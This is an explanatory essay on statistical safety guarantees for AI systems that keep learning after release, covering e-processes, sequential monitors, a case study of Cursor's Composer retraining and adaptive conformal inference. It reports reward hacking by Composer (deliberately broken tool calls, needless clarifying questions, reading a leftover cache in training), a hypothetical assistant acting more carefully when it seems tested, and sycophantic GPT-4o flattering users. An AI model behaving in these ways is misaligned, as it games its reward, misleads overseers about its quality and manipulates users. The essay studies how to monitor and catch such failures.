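# Anytime and on-average safety guarantees for AI systems that keep learning

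## What a safety guarantee over time can promise

Continual learning means letting an AI system keep changing after its release. The changes may affect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the memory, prompts and tools around it. Examples include a coding assistant that learns from the suggestions its users accept and an agent that rewrites its own instructions between tasks. A safety guarantee for such a system is a mathematical statement about how often, or with what probability, it will fail while it keeps changing. Guarantees vary widely in strength. One may cover only the version produced at the end of training, another may cover the average over a long run, and another may cover every moment of a run with no fixed end. The theory behind this last kind comes mostly from sequential statistics, which Abraham Wald and others founded in the 1940s to deal with data that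 arrive one observation at a time.

Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from an AI governance research group, uses a narrower definition of learning that counts only changes to the weights. It does so because a developer can delete a harmful document from a system's memory, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The wider definition is more useful for a guarantee, because a new prompt or tool can change a system's behaviour as much as new weights can.

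### Why a test of the frozen model does not carry over

Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then release it. Under this routine the evaluators and the users deal with the same object, and a test result stays valid until the next version. Suppose the model gets through 299 randomly chosen tasks without a failure. A model with a failure rate of 1% or more would manage that with probability at most 0.99^299, just under 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Now let the model learn from its users for a month. Write r(θ) for the failure rate of version θ, θ(0) for the version in the test and θ(t) for the version in use after t steps. Then

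r(θ(t)) = r(θ(0)) + [r(θ(t)) − r(θ(0))]

and the 299 results bear only on r(θ(0)). The change in brackets needs a bound of its own. A limit on how far the weights may move does not supply one, unless somebody also knows how sharply the failure rate can respond to a small move.

Oxford AIGI describes how that change could grow without an attacker in an imaginary assistant called CodeBot. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them than it was when tested. Many users who object to its refusals turn out to be honest, and because CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it starts to refuse less. It may also learn to behave more carefully on inputs that look like a test. Weekly evaluations help less than one would hope because the evaluation sessions can enter the training data, and the model may then learn to pass them.

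In January 2026 Oxford AIGI judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. Some narrower products already used it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* for reinforcement learning that continues after release. They describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers need only one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders with an algorithm that updates itself from live results. Behdin and colleagues think such learning is worthwhile because the conditions a released system faces keep changing. The system's own actions alter its environment, outside conditions shift, the operators' goals change, and situations arise that training never covered. These changes also make an old safety test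 less reliable, even for a model that is no longer updated.

Safety is harder to guarantee when a system can influence its own testing. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that many older theorems on learning assume the learner has no influence on the stream of tasks or on the evaluator. An agent that produces its own training data, tools and reward models violates this assumption, so the theorems no longer apply, though the learning doesn't necessarily go wrong. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore asks for a process, instead of a single audit, that checks whether the earlier safety properties still hold whenever a capability is added.

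### Five kinds of guarantee

The system makes decisions at steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. B(t) is an event that the developer has named in advance as a failure at step t, such as a single harmful output or the acceptance of an update that makes the system worse. L(t) is 1 if B(t) occurs and 0 otherwise, and A(n) = (L(1) + … + L(n))/n is the share of failures among the first n decisions. P stands for probability and E for expected value, the mean over many imagined repetitions of the whole run.

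| Guarantee | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-training | P(r(θ(N)) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ for the final version θ(N) | Any number of failures before step N |
| In expectation | E[A(n)] ≤ ε for a stated n | A few runs in which every decision fails |
| Long-run average | A(n) settles at or below ε as n grows without limit | Bursts of any finite length |
| Per-decision | P(L(t) = 1, given the past) ≤ ε at every t | A failure sooner or later, almost surely in a long run |
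| Anytime | P(B(t) happens at some t ≥ 1) ≤ α | Anything at all, in a fraction α of runs |

The bounds on an expectation and on a long-run average are both on-average guarantees. Neither excludes a bad stretch.

A per-decision guarantee implies both average guarantees. Averaging it over the steps gives E[A(n)] ≤ ε, and a law of large numbers for dependent observations gives the bound on the long-run average on almost every run. Neither average guarantee implies the per-decision one. A system that fails on every hundredth decision and no others has an average failure rate of 1%, but anyone who knows the schedule can predict each failure.

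The two averages can also differ. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being released with a hidden flaw, and it fails on every decision if it has the flaw and never fails otherwise. The expected failure frequency is 1%, but the frequency in any actual run is either 0% or 100%. Conversely, a system that fails on its first 10,000 decisions and never again has a long-run average of zero, but its expected failure frequency over those 10,000 decisions is 100%.

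An anytime guarantee against any failure at all implies the bound in expectation, because the chance of failing at a given step cannot exceed the chance of ever failing. It does not imply the bound on the long-run average in every run, or the per-decision bound. In the hidden-flaw example, the system has a 1% chance of ever failing, so it meets an anytime guarantee at α = 1%. But if it does fail, it keeps failing, and after the first failure the probability of the next one, given the past, is 1. Conversely, a per-decision bound does not imply an anytime guarantee. A system that fails independently with probability 1% at each step meets a per-decision bound of 1%, but it will eventually fail with probability 1.

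Unlike the other guarantees, an end-of-training guarantee covers only the final system. A robot could fall 5,000 times while learning to walk and still satisfy a strict bound. The falls are harmless if they happen in a simulator. But a system that learns in use has no protected training period, and it often has no final version for the guarantee to cover.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a developer tests every proposed update before installing it, and the test wrongly passes a bad update 1% of the time. If all the proposals are bad and the errors are independent, the probability of no bad approvals in 100 proposals is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. After 500 proposals it is above 99%. The expected rate is still only one bad approval per hundred proposals, but a single bad update may make later approvals unreliable if it disables the next test.

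Independence is an idealisation. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) notes that the decisions of the gate, the rule that accepts or rejects candidates, influence which candidates come up later. Without independence, the true figure for 100 updates could lie anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same runs, to 100%, if no two ever do. Whatever the dependence, the chance of at least one bad approval is never more than the sum of the chances at the separate updates, so a developer who wants 5% for the whole run can treat it as an error budget and divide it among the updates. If the number of updates is unlimited, the shares have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. For example, giving the nth update a share of 5%/(n(n + 1)) makes the shares add up to exactly 5%. The first update then gets 2.5%, the tenth about 0.045% and the hundredth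 about 0.0005%. A test that strict needs far more data or rejects many good candidates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) makes a finite sum of this kind one of its two conditions for safe self-improvement. The other is that the system keeps accepting improvements forever, and meeting either condition makes the other harder to meet.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* takes the on-average approach and sets a budget for unacceptable updates over the whole process. An update is unacceptable if it lowers the system's mean score on its tasks by ε or more. Smaller losses are allowed, but they can add up. If ε is one percentage point, fifty accepted updates that each lower the score by 0.9 points would lower it by 45 points in total without using any of the budget.

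An average over decisions can also hide failures that accumulate in a burst. A failure rate of 1% over a million decisions allows 10,000 failures, which may all come in a row. Cursor Tab receives a million requests in under four minutes, so an average over a million would at least expose the burst soon afterwards. In a system that makes a thousand decisions a day, the same burst would last ten days.

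Checking the average at every step, and not only at the end, catches some bursts of failures but misses others, depending on when they occur. If a system fails on its first 10,000 decisions, its average failure rate is 100%, and it needs another 990,000 correct decisions to bring the rate down to 1%. If it makes 990,000 correct decisions first and then fails 10,000 times in a row, the rate rises from zero and reaches 1% only at the last failure, so it never exceeds a 1% limit. A guarantee that holds at all times can therefore still be a guarantee about an average, and an operator who fears bursts needs a bound on single decisions or on short windows.

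### Why a repeated test always ends in a false alarm

An operator who wants to know whether a system is still safe will naturally check the data as they come in. In an ordinary significance test, the operator tries to refute a null hypothesis, such as "the failure rate is still at most 1%", and rejects it if the p-value is at or below a threshold α, often 5%. For any sample size fixed in advance, the chance of rejecting a true null is at most α, but this guarantee does not hold when the operator decides when to stop by looking at the data.

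A test run on fresh data every day at the 5% level has a 0.95^365 chance, about one in 135 million, of getting through a year without a false alarm. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) warns operators of deployed prediction models about this kind of repeated testing.

Testing all the data so far, instead of each day's alone, delays a false positive but does not prevent it. When a record grows from 1,000 observations to 100,000, 99% of the longer record is new, so the test on it is nearly independent of the earlier one and has its own chance of crossing the threshold by luck. The same is true each time the record grows another hundredfold, which happens infinitely often in an endless run. For typical tests, the p-value of a true null will therefore drop below 5% at some point with probability one. Statisticians have known this since the 1940s, and Frank Anscombe named it "sampling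 to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The practice is common nonetheless. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

The same data can give different p-values under different plans for when to stop. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give the example of eight coin tosses with seven heads, the last five of them in a row. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row, it is 0.078. A scientist who receives the eight results without the plan cannot tell which p-value is right. An operator is in the same position with a system that may run for years and that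 managers may withdraw at any time for their own reasons.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

A different measure of evidence, the e-value, avoids this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity X, computed from the data, with E[X] ≤ 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the payout of a ticket that costs $1. If the null is true, the ticket pays at most $1 on average, so a payout of $20 is either luck or a sign that the null is false. Under the null, the probability of a payout of $20 or more is at most 1/20, since a higher probability would by itself push the average above $1.

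Over time the bettor puts the winnings into the next ticket, and the payouts multiply. Start with M(0) = 1 and at each step multiply by a factor whose expected value, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 1 under the null. The bettor may choose each factor in the light of all earlier data, but must choose it before the next observation arrives. The running product M(t) is then an e-process. In general an e-process is any nonnegative sequence with

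E[M(τ)] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ, whenever the null is true.

A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has already happened. For example, "stop at the second failure" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the first failure" is not, because it requires knowing the future. If each factor in a running product has mean at most 1, the product's mean is also at most 1 at any stopping time, because stopping is equivalent to multiplying by 1 from then on.

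Ville's inequality turns this into an anytime guarantee. If M is an e-process and the null is true, then

P(M(t) ≥ 1/α at some t ≥ 1) ≤ α.

The proof, which *SCARCE* (2026) writes out in full for running products, stops the process at its first crossing. Let τ be the first step at which M(t) reaches 1/α, with τ infinite if that never happens. Pick any n and quit at τ or at n, whichever comes first. This is a stopping time, so the expected value of M there is at most 1. In the runs where τ ≤ n, M is at least 1/α when the bettor quits. In the others it is at least 0. Hence

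1 ≥ E[M(min(τ, n))] ≥ (1/α) · P(τ ≤ n),

which gives P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α. The bound does not depend on n, so it still holds when n grows without limit, and P(τ is finite) ≤ α.

The argument does not require the operator to fix a sample size, a number of looks or a reason for stopping in advance. Ramdas and Wang show that the converse also holds, so every sequential test whose chance of ever rejecting a true null is at most α can be written as a rule that rejects when some e-process crosses 1/α. A developer who wants this anytime guarantee is therefore using an e-process, even if only implicitly.

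The counterpart of these tests in estimation is the confidence sequence. A 95% confidence interval for a failure rate contains the true rate with probability 95% at one sample size, while a confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain it at once with that probability. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) attributes the difference to where "for all t" appears. Ordinary intervals satisfy "for all t, P(interval t contains the truth) ≥ 95%", and a confidence sequence satisfies "P(for all t, interval t contains the truth) ≥ 95%". A confidence sequence can be built by running an e-process against every possible value of the rate and keeping, at each step, the values against which the evidence is still below 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the true value is ever dropped is at most 5%. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary ones, which narrow in proportion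 to 1/√n. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences whose width also goes to zero. The best rate for them carries an extra factor of about √(log log n), which grows so slowly that in practice the intervals are wider only by a modest multiple.

Jean Ville proved the inequality in his 1939 thesis on the foundations of probability. In the 1940s Wald introduced his sequential test, which multiplies likelihood ratios, which are e-values, and stops when the product leaves a fixed band. Ramdas and Wang compare it with the best test that uses a fixed number of tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. With a 5% chance of each kind of error, the fixed test needs 280 tosses and Wald's needs about 139 on average. Testing as one goes can therefore reduce the data needed, though it can also increase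 it. Wald's guarantee held only for one stopping rule that the tester chose beforehand. Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling removed that requirement in 1967 with the confidence sequence. Few statisticians worked on these ideas until about 2017. A group of researchers settled on the word "e-value" in a video call in 2020, and Ramdas, Grünwald, Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer published their synthesis in 2023.

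### A monitor worked by hand

Let the null hypothesis be that a system fails on at most 1% of its decisions. Start the evidence at 1. Multiply it by 10.9 after every failure and by 0.9 after every success. At a failure rate of exactly 1% the expected factor is

0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109 + 0.891 = 1.

At a rate r, the expected factor is 0.9 + 10r, which is below 1 whenever r is below 1%. The running product is therefore an e-process for the whole null hypothesis, not only for a rate of exactly 1%. The two factors come from a likelihood ratio that Ramdas and Wang give for yes-or-no data. It compares a rate of 10.9% with a rate of 1%, which gives 0.109/0.01 = 10.9 for a yes and 0.891/0.99 = 0.9 for a no.

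An alarm that sounds when the product reaches 20 has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%. If the second failure comes after 16 successes, the product is 10.9² × 0.9^16 = 118.8 × 0.185, or about 22.0, and the alarm sounds. If it comes after 17 successes, the product is 19.8 and the alarm does not sound. Two failures in only 18 decisions are rare enough at a true failure rate of 1% for the 5% bound to hold over an unlimited run.

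The calculation requires only that, at each step, the probability of failure given the past is at most 1%. The decisions need not be independent, and the system can change over time. A model that changes after every decision still satisfies the null hypothesis if each version stays within the 1% limit on the task it faces, so e-processes suit continual learning.

They can also miss many real changes. On a typical run, the product grows or shrinks according to the average logarithm of the factor, r × ln 10.9 + (1 − r) × ln 0.9, where r is the failure rate. This average is negative for every failure rate below about 4.2%. If a system fails 3% of the time, three times the limit, the evidence will shrink towards zero on most long runs, and the alarm may never sound. The 5% bound still holds, but the test has low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real change.

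Smaller stakes allow the evidence to grow at lower failure rates. With a factor of 2 for a failure and 0.98/0.99 for a success, the expected factor at a 1% failure rate is again exactly 1, and the evidence grows at any rate above about 1.4%. It reaches 20 in roughly 270 decisions at a 3% failure rate. At 10.9% it needs about 45, while the larger stakes need about 18. An operator who doesn't want to guess the failure rate in advance can run both and take the average, because the average of two e-processes is an e-process. One of them then has to reach 40 by itself for the average to be sure of reaching 20. This lengthens the wait only a little, from about 270 to 340 decisions at a 3% failure rate and from about 18 to 22 at 10.9%.

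A long run of successes delays the alarm if the system later starts to fail. After 100 successes in a row, the evidence in the original scheme has fallen to 0.00003, and the system must fail six times in a row before the alarm sounds. After 1,000 successes, it must fail 46 times in a row. Farran addresses this by starting a new e-process at every step and adding them all up with weights 1/(t(t + 1)), which sum to 1. A process that starts when the system changes is not held down by earlier successes, but the later a process starts, the smaller its weight and the more evidence it needs.

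### False alarms and failures

The 5% in the worked example is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm on a system that keeps to the limit. It does not limit how often a system that exceeds the limit fails before the alarm, or guarantee that an alarm comes. Farran's PITMonitor has a similar limitation. It tracks calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and what happens, and bounds the chance of ever raising an alarm while calibration stays stable. Its null hypothesis includes models with stable but wrong probabilities, so a model that was overconfident on its first day and remains so should raise no alarm. This suits a detector of change, but it makes the guarantee poor evidence that the model is safe. Other monitors control the average run length, the mean time until the first false alarm, instead of bounding the chance of one.

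To bound bad approvals, the developer has to reverse the test and make the null hypothesis that a candidate version fails at least 1% of the time, so that evidence against the null is evidence for the candidate. The most aggressive bet multiplies the evidence by 1/0.99 after each success and by 0 after a failure, from which it can't recover. It needs 299 successes in a row to reach 20, the same number as in the test of the frozen model. A less aggressive bet multiplies the evidence by about 1.005 after each success and halves it after each failure. It needs 595 successes if there are no failures, and about 138 more for each failure. Two quick failures can raise an alarm, while an approval at the same level of error takes hundreds of decisions, because failures are rare under both hypotheses and a success carries little information.

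There are also methods that bound the failures of the running system directly. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) treats a language model that may either release an answer or abstain. Its main theorem bounds the error rate among the released answers, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ the bound holds at all times at once:

error rate so far ≤ α + average drift allowance + a slack that shrinks roughly as 1/√N,

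where N is the number of answers released. Abstaining does not reduce the slack, since only released answers count towards N. This is an anytime guarantee about an average, and the inequality alone would permit the late burst of 10,000 failures. It is nevertheless a statement about the harm users meet, which PITMonitor's bound is not. It also asks for more. Ville's inequality for a monitor needs only a correct description of the safe case (for PITMonitor, that the order of the observations carries no information while calibration is stable). The theorem on released answers needs a stability condition on the model and a drift allowance for each period at least as large as the drift that really occurs. If the model changes faster than the allowance, the theorem no longer covers the error rate.

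## A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor is a code editor built around AI models. It includes Tab, which completes code, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks by reading the relevant files, running commands and changing the code. Cursor has trained both on users' responses to their output, and has released new versions of Composer as often as every five hours. Its account of the process gives no mathematical guarantee. Cursor judges new versions by their scores on test tasks and by averages over users, so the case shows how much assurance such averages provide when a system changes several times a day.

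### From user actions to reward

Reinforcement learning makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and actions that earned a low one less likely. Tab's reward depends on whether the user accepts a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

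0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so a model that maximises its reward makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

The training method itself requires frequent releases. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the model takes action a when the code is in state s, and R for the reward. The policy gradient theorem states that

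gradient of E[R] = E[R × gradient of log π(a|s)],

where a gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to raise a quantity fastest. Cursor can estimate the right-hand side from its users' reactions, but only if the suggestions came from the version it is about to update. After each update it needs fresh data, which means releasing the new version.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Nearly all of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

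*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, which produces a new checkpoint, or saved version. Cursor tests the checkpoint on its evaluation suites for significant regressions (losses of quality relative to the previous version) and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated environments, but finds programmers much harder to simulate than their computers.

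Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the suites, CursorBench. Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. This makes the test realistic, but it may still miss small regressions. On a suite of 500 tasks with a pass rate near 60%, chance typically moves the score by about two points, so a checkpoint that is one point worse would often get through. Test material can also leak into training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that an old copy of the company's code accidentally entered that model's training data and gave it an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

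Cursor also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. Cursor did not mention it in *Introducing Composer 2.5* in May 2026, or when it introduced Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.7 later. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026). In November, Cursor's *Available models* still listed Composer 2.5 but named Grok 4.7 as the flagship.

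### Two ways to cheat the reward

Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the job better. Composer did this in two ways. The first involved tool calls, which it uses to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

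Composer's other hack was to ask clarifying questions instead of writing code. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so asking a question let it avoid a penalty for bad code. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

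Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and will object, so each hack becomes a bug report. This argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both hacks exploited places where it did not. Monitoring exposed the needless questions, and monitoring tools also caught Composer 2.5 cheating in simulated training, where it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Users may well object to hacks, but Cursor's account gives little evidence that this is how hacks are caught.

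### Why the average can improve anyway

Suppose Composer receives 100 requests. Eighty are routine, and users keep 90% of its edits on those. Twenty are risky, and users keep 40%. If Composer edits every time, users keep 72 + 8 = 80 of 100 edits, or 80%. If it instead asks a needless question on five of the risky requests, they keep 72 + 6 = 78 of 95 edits, or 82.1%. That is a relative increase of 2.6%, slightly more than in Cursor's A/B test, although the model writes no better code and users get fewer edits they want. Latency may improve too, since a question is quicker to write than an edit. There is no evidence that Cursor's gain arose this way, but the percentage alone doesn't rule it out.

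Counting kept edits per request would reveal the problem in this example, because the number falls from 80 to 78 per hundred requests. But it would not help with a rare fault. If an update ruins 1% of sessions and makes the other 99% slightly better, the average over all sessions can still rise.

Worse, users may like the fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

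OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the update. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI relied on the users' positive reactions and launched the update.

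By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then decided that behavioural faults such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even small changes along with their known limitations. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. That seems right, but the lesson is hard for Cursor to apply, because its model changes almost five times a day rather than every few months, and experts can hardly spend days with each version.

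### A year of checkpoints

A checkpoint every five hours comes to as many as 24 × 365/5 = 1,752 a year. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of being a bad approval, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one in the year is then

1 − 0.999^1752 ≈ 83%.

The 0.1% is an illustration, and the true figure would be hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of bad approvals is below 0.1%, Cursor would need about 3,000 checkpoints in a row without one, or 1.7 years of releases. To keep the chance of any bad approval during a year at 5%, Cursor could allow each checkpoint a chance of only about 0.003% if it divided the error budget evenly.

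A defender of averages could reply that the 83% matters less than it seems. The expected number of bad approvals is 1.75 a year. If the next checkpoint corrects each of them after five hours, users spend under nine hours a year with a bad version. Programmers can inspect a poor edit and undo it, and real users run into problems that no simulation contains. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that training on data from an older version makes the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps, so a long safety test between checkpoints could also make the training worse.

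This works well against faults that somebody notices quickly. But each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights, so a flaw can persist until the rewards or the engineers correct it. OpenAI took three days to recognise the sycophancy and another to finish removing it. In four days, Cursor's cycle would produce about 19 more checkpoints, each trained on reactions to a flawed predecessor. A rollback also doesn't remove code that users have already accepted. Judging a model by its average is reasonable when the fault is annoying suggestions, but not when an agent might delete somebody's database.

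### Sequential tests in a staged rollout

Software companies often release an update to a small share of users first. They compare this group, the canary, with a control group on the old version, then widen the release or withdraw it. Engineers want to watch the comparison continuously, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) solves this problem using tests with an anytime guarantee against false alarms, and applies them in two case studies at Netflix.

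The Netflix tests compare whole distributions, not only averages. A test of stochastic order checks whether one version's measurements, such as loading delays, tend to be larger across the whole range. A test of equality in distribution checks for any difference, so it can detect an update that slows the software for a tenth of users and speeds it up for everyone else, even if the mean delay stays the same.

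The method is simple enough to do by hand when the data are counts of errors. The candidate and the incumbent each receive a random half of the traffic, so if they are equally reliable, the next error is equally likely to come from either. The evidence against the candidate starts at 1 and is multiplied by 4/3 for each candidate error and by 2/3 for each incumbent error. The operator withdraws the candidate if the product reaches 20. The expected factor is 1 if the versions are equally reliable and lower if the candidate is better, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever withdrawing a candidate that is no worse is at most 5%. If the candidate makes twice as many errors as the incumbent, the product reaches 20 after about 53 errors in total. The test remains valid when the overall error rate changes during the day, because it depends only on how the errors are split between the versions.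 Lindon and Malek develop tests for counts under such changing conditions in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*.

LaunchDarkly, which sells software for managing releases, adopted sequential tests and a correction for watching many metrics. According to its *Product Updates*, these changes made false alarms rarer but slowed detection in some cases.

To limit bad approvals instead, Cursor would need to reverse the test, with the null hypothesis that the candidate produces at least 10% more errors than the incumbent. The evidence then grows by a factor of 1.05 when the incumbent makes an error and shrinks by a factor of 21/22 when the candidate does. If the two are equal, it takes about 2,600 errors to reach the threshold of 20. Holding the chance of any such bad approval to 5% over all 1,752 checkpoints raises the threshold to 35,040, but the number of errors only to about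 9,200, because the evidence multiplies. At an error rate of 1%, that is 920,000 requests, or just over three minutes of Tab's traffic. A large service therefore has enough traffic to support a guarantee for the whole year on common errors that software can count.

A test of this kind would probably have caught a sudden jump in broken tool calls, if someone had been counting them. A slow increase is harder to detect. If the rate of broken calls grows by 1% with each checkpoint, it doubles in about two weeks, but a test that compares each checkpoint with the one before needs roughly 240,000 broken calls to detect the difference. Comparing the newest checkpoint with a version from two weeks earlier would take only about 53 broken calls, but Cursor would have to keep some users on the old version, and they would miss two weeks of improvements.

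A test for a fall in the share of edits kept would have missed the increase in clarifying questions, since that share can rise as Composer asks more of them. A test of how often Composer makes edits would have raised an alarm, but engineers would still have had to decide whether the extra questions were useful. Checking GPT-4o's A/B data more often would not have helped, because users' ratings favoured the sycophantic version. To catch the change, a test would have needed a measure of sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process lacked. A longer first stage would have exposed fewer people while OpenAI followed up on the testers' doubts.

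Some harm also appears too late for a canary lasting a few hours to catch. Composer's users usually respond to an edit within an hour, but a security hole in the code they kept may go unnoticed for months. By then, Cursor could have replaced the checkpoint hundreds of times.

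## Prediction sets that are right on average in the long run

Cursor compares its checkpoints by averages, with no mathematical limit on how far an average can be from its target. A statistical method called adaptive conformal inference (ACI) provides such a limit for systems that answer with a set of possibilities, such as a range for tomorrow's electricity demand or a shortlist of documents. It works for any data and any model, including a model that changes after every prediction. The limit applies only to the average, so long runs of wrong answers remain possible.

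### From a fixed threshold to a moving one

Conformal prediction turns a model's answers into sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability, say 90%. The developer takes 999 cases from outside the training data and scores each by how far the model's answer was from the truth. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold, and the prediction set for a new case consists of every answer that would score at or below it. If the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the score of the new case's true answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the set contains the truth with probability 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets.

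The argument fails once the system keeps learning, because the old scores describe an earlier model and perhaps easier cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed 10% by a number α_t that moves after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 if the set at step t misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. The threshold at step t is set so that a fraction 1 − α_t of recent scores are at or below it. A miss lowers α_t and enlarges the next set, while a hit raises α_t and shrinks it. If α_t falls below 0, the system gives the set of all possible answers. If α_t rises above 1, it gives the empty set.

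These two extremes keep α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0 a miss is impossible, so α_t must rise, and above 1 a miss is certain, so it must fall. A single step is shorter than γ, so α_t cannot overshoot either end by more than that. Now add up the updates from step 1 to step T. Everything between the first value and the last cancels, which leaves

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses),

or, after rearranging,

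average error − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

Because α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the average error differs from α by at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT), which shrinks to zero as T grows.

The proof uses no probabilities and requires no assumptions about the data or the model. *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, a 2024 paper, points out that even completely random prediction sets satisfy the bound, as long as the system gives the full set and the empty set at the two extremes. A developer can therefore retrain the model at every step without affecting the guarantee, but the system must receive the true answer after each prediction.

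### How long a burst can last

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With α = α_1 = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.905/5 = 0.181, which allows an average error of up to 28%. Since α_t cannot fall below −0.005, the identity above gives a tighter limit of 0.1 + 0.105/5, or 12.1%, on the average error over the first 1,000 steps. But a later stretch of 1,000 steps may begin with α_t near its highest value, and then the limit is about 30%.

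The error rate during a single burst can be much higher than these averages. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045. Starting from 0.1, the system can miss 23 times in a row before α_t drops below 0, when the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss. Starting from the highest value, it can miss 223 times in a row. Reaching that value from 0.1 takes at least 1,800 hits, since each hit raises α_t by only 0.0005. A long easy period is dangerous because it leaves the system with very small sets when conditions change. After 1,800 hits and then 223 misses in a row, the average error over the whole run is still only 11.0%.

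ACI still guarantees more than a long-run average, which would allow bursts of misses of any finite length. Any n consecutive predictions include at most 0.1n + 202 misses. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) shows that if a run starts at α_1 = 0.1, the total number of misses never exceeds 10% of the predictions so far by more than 21.

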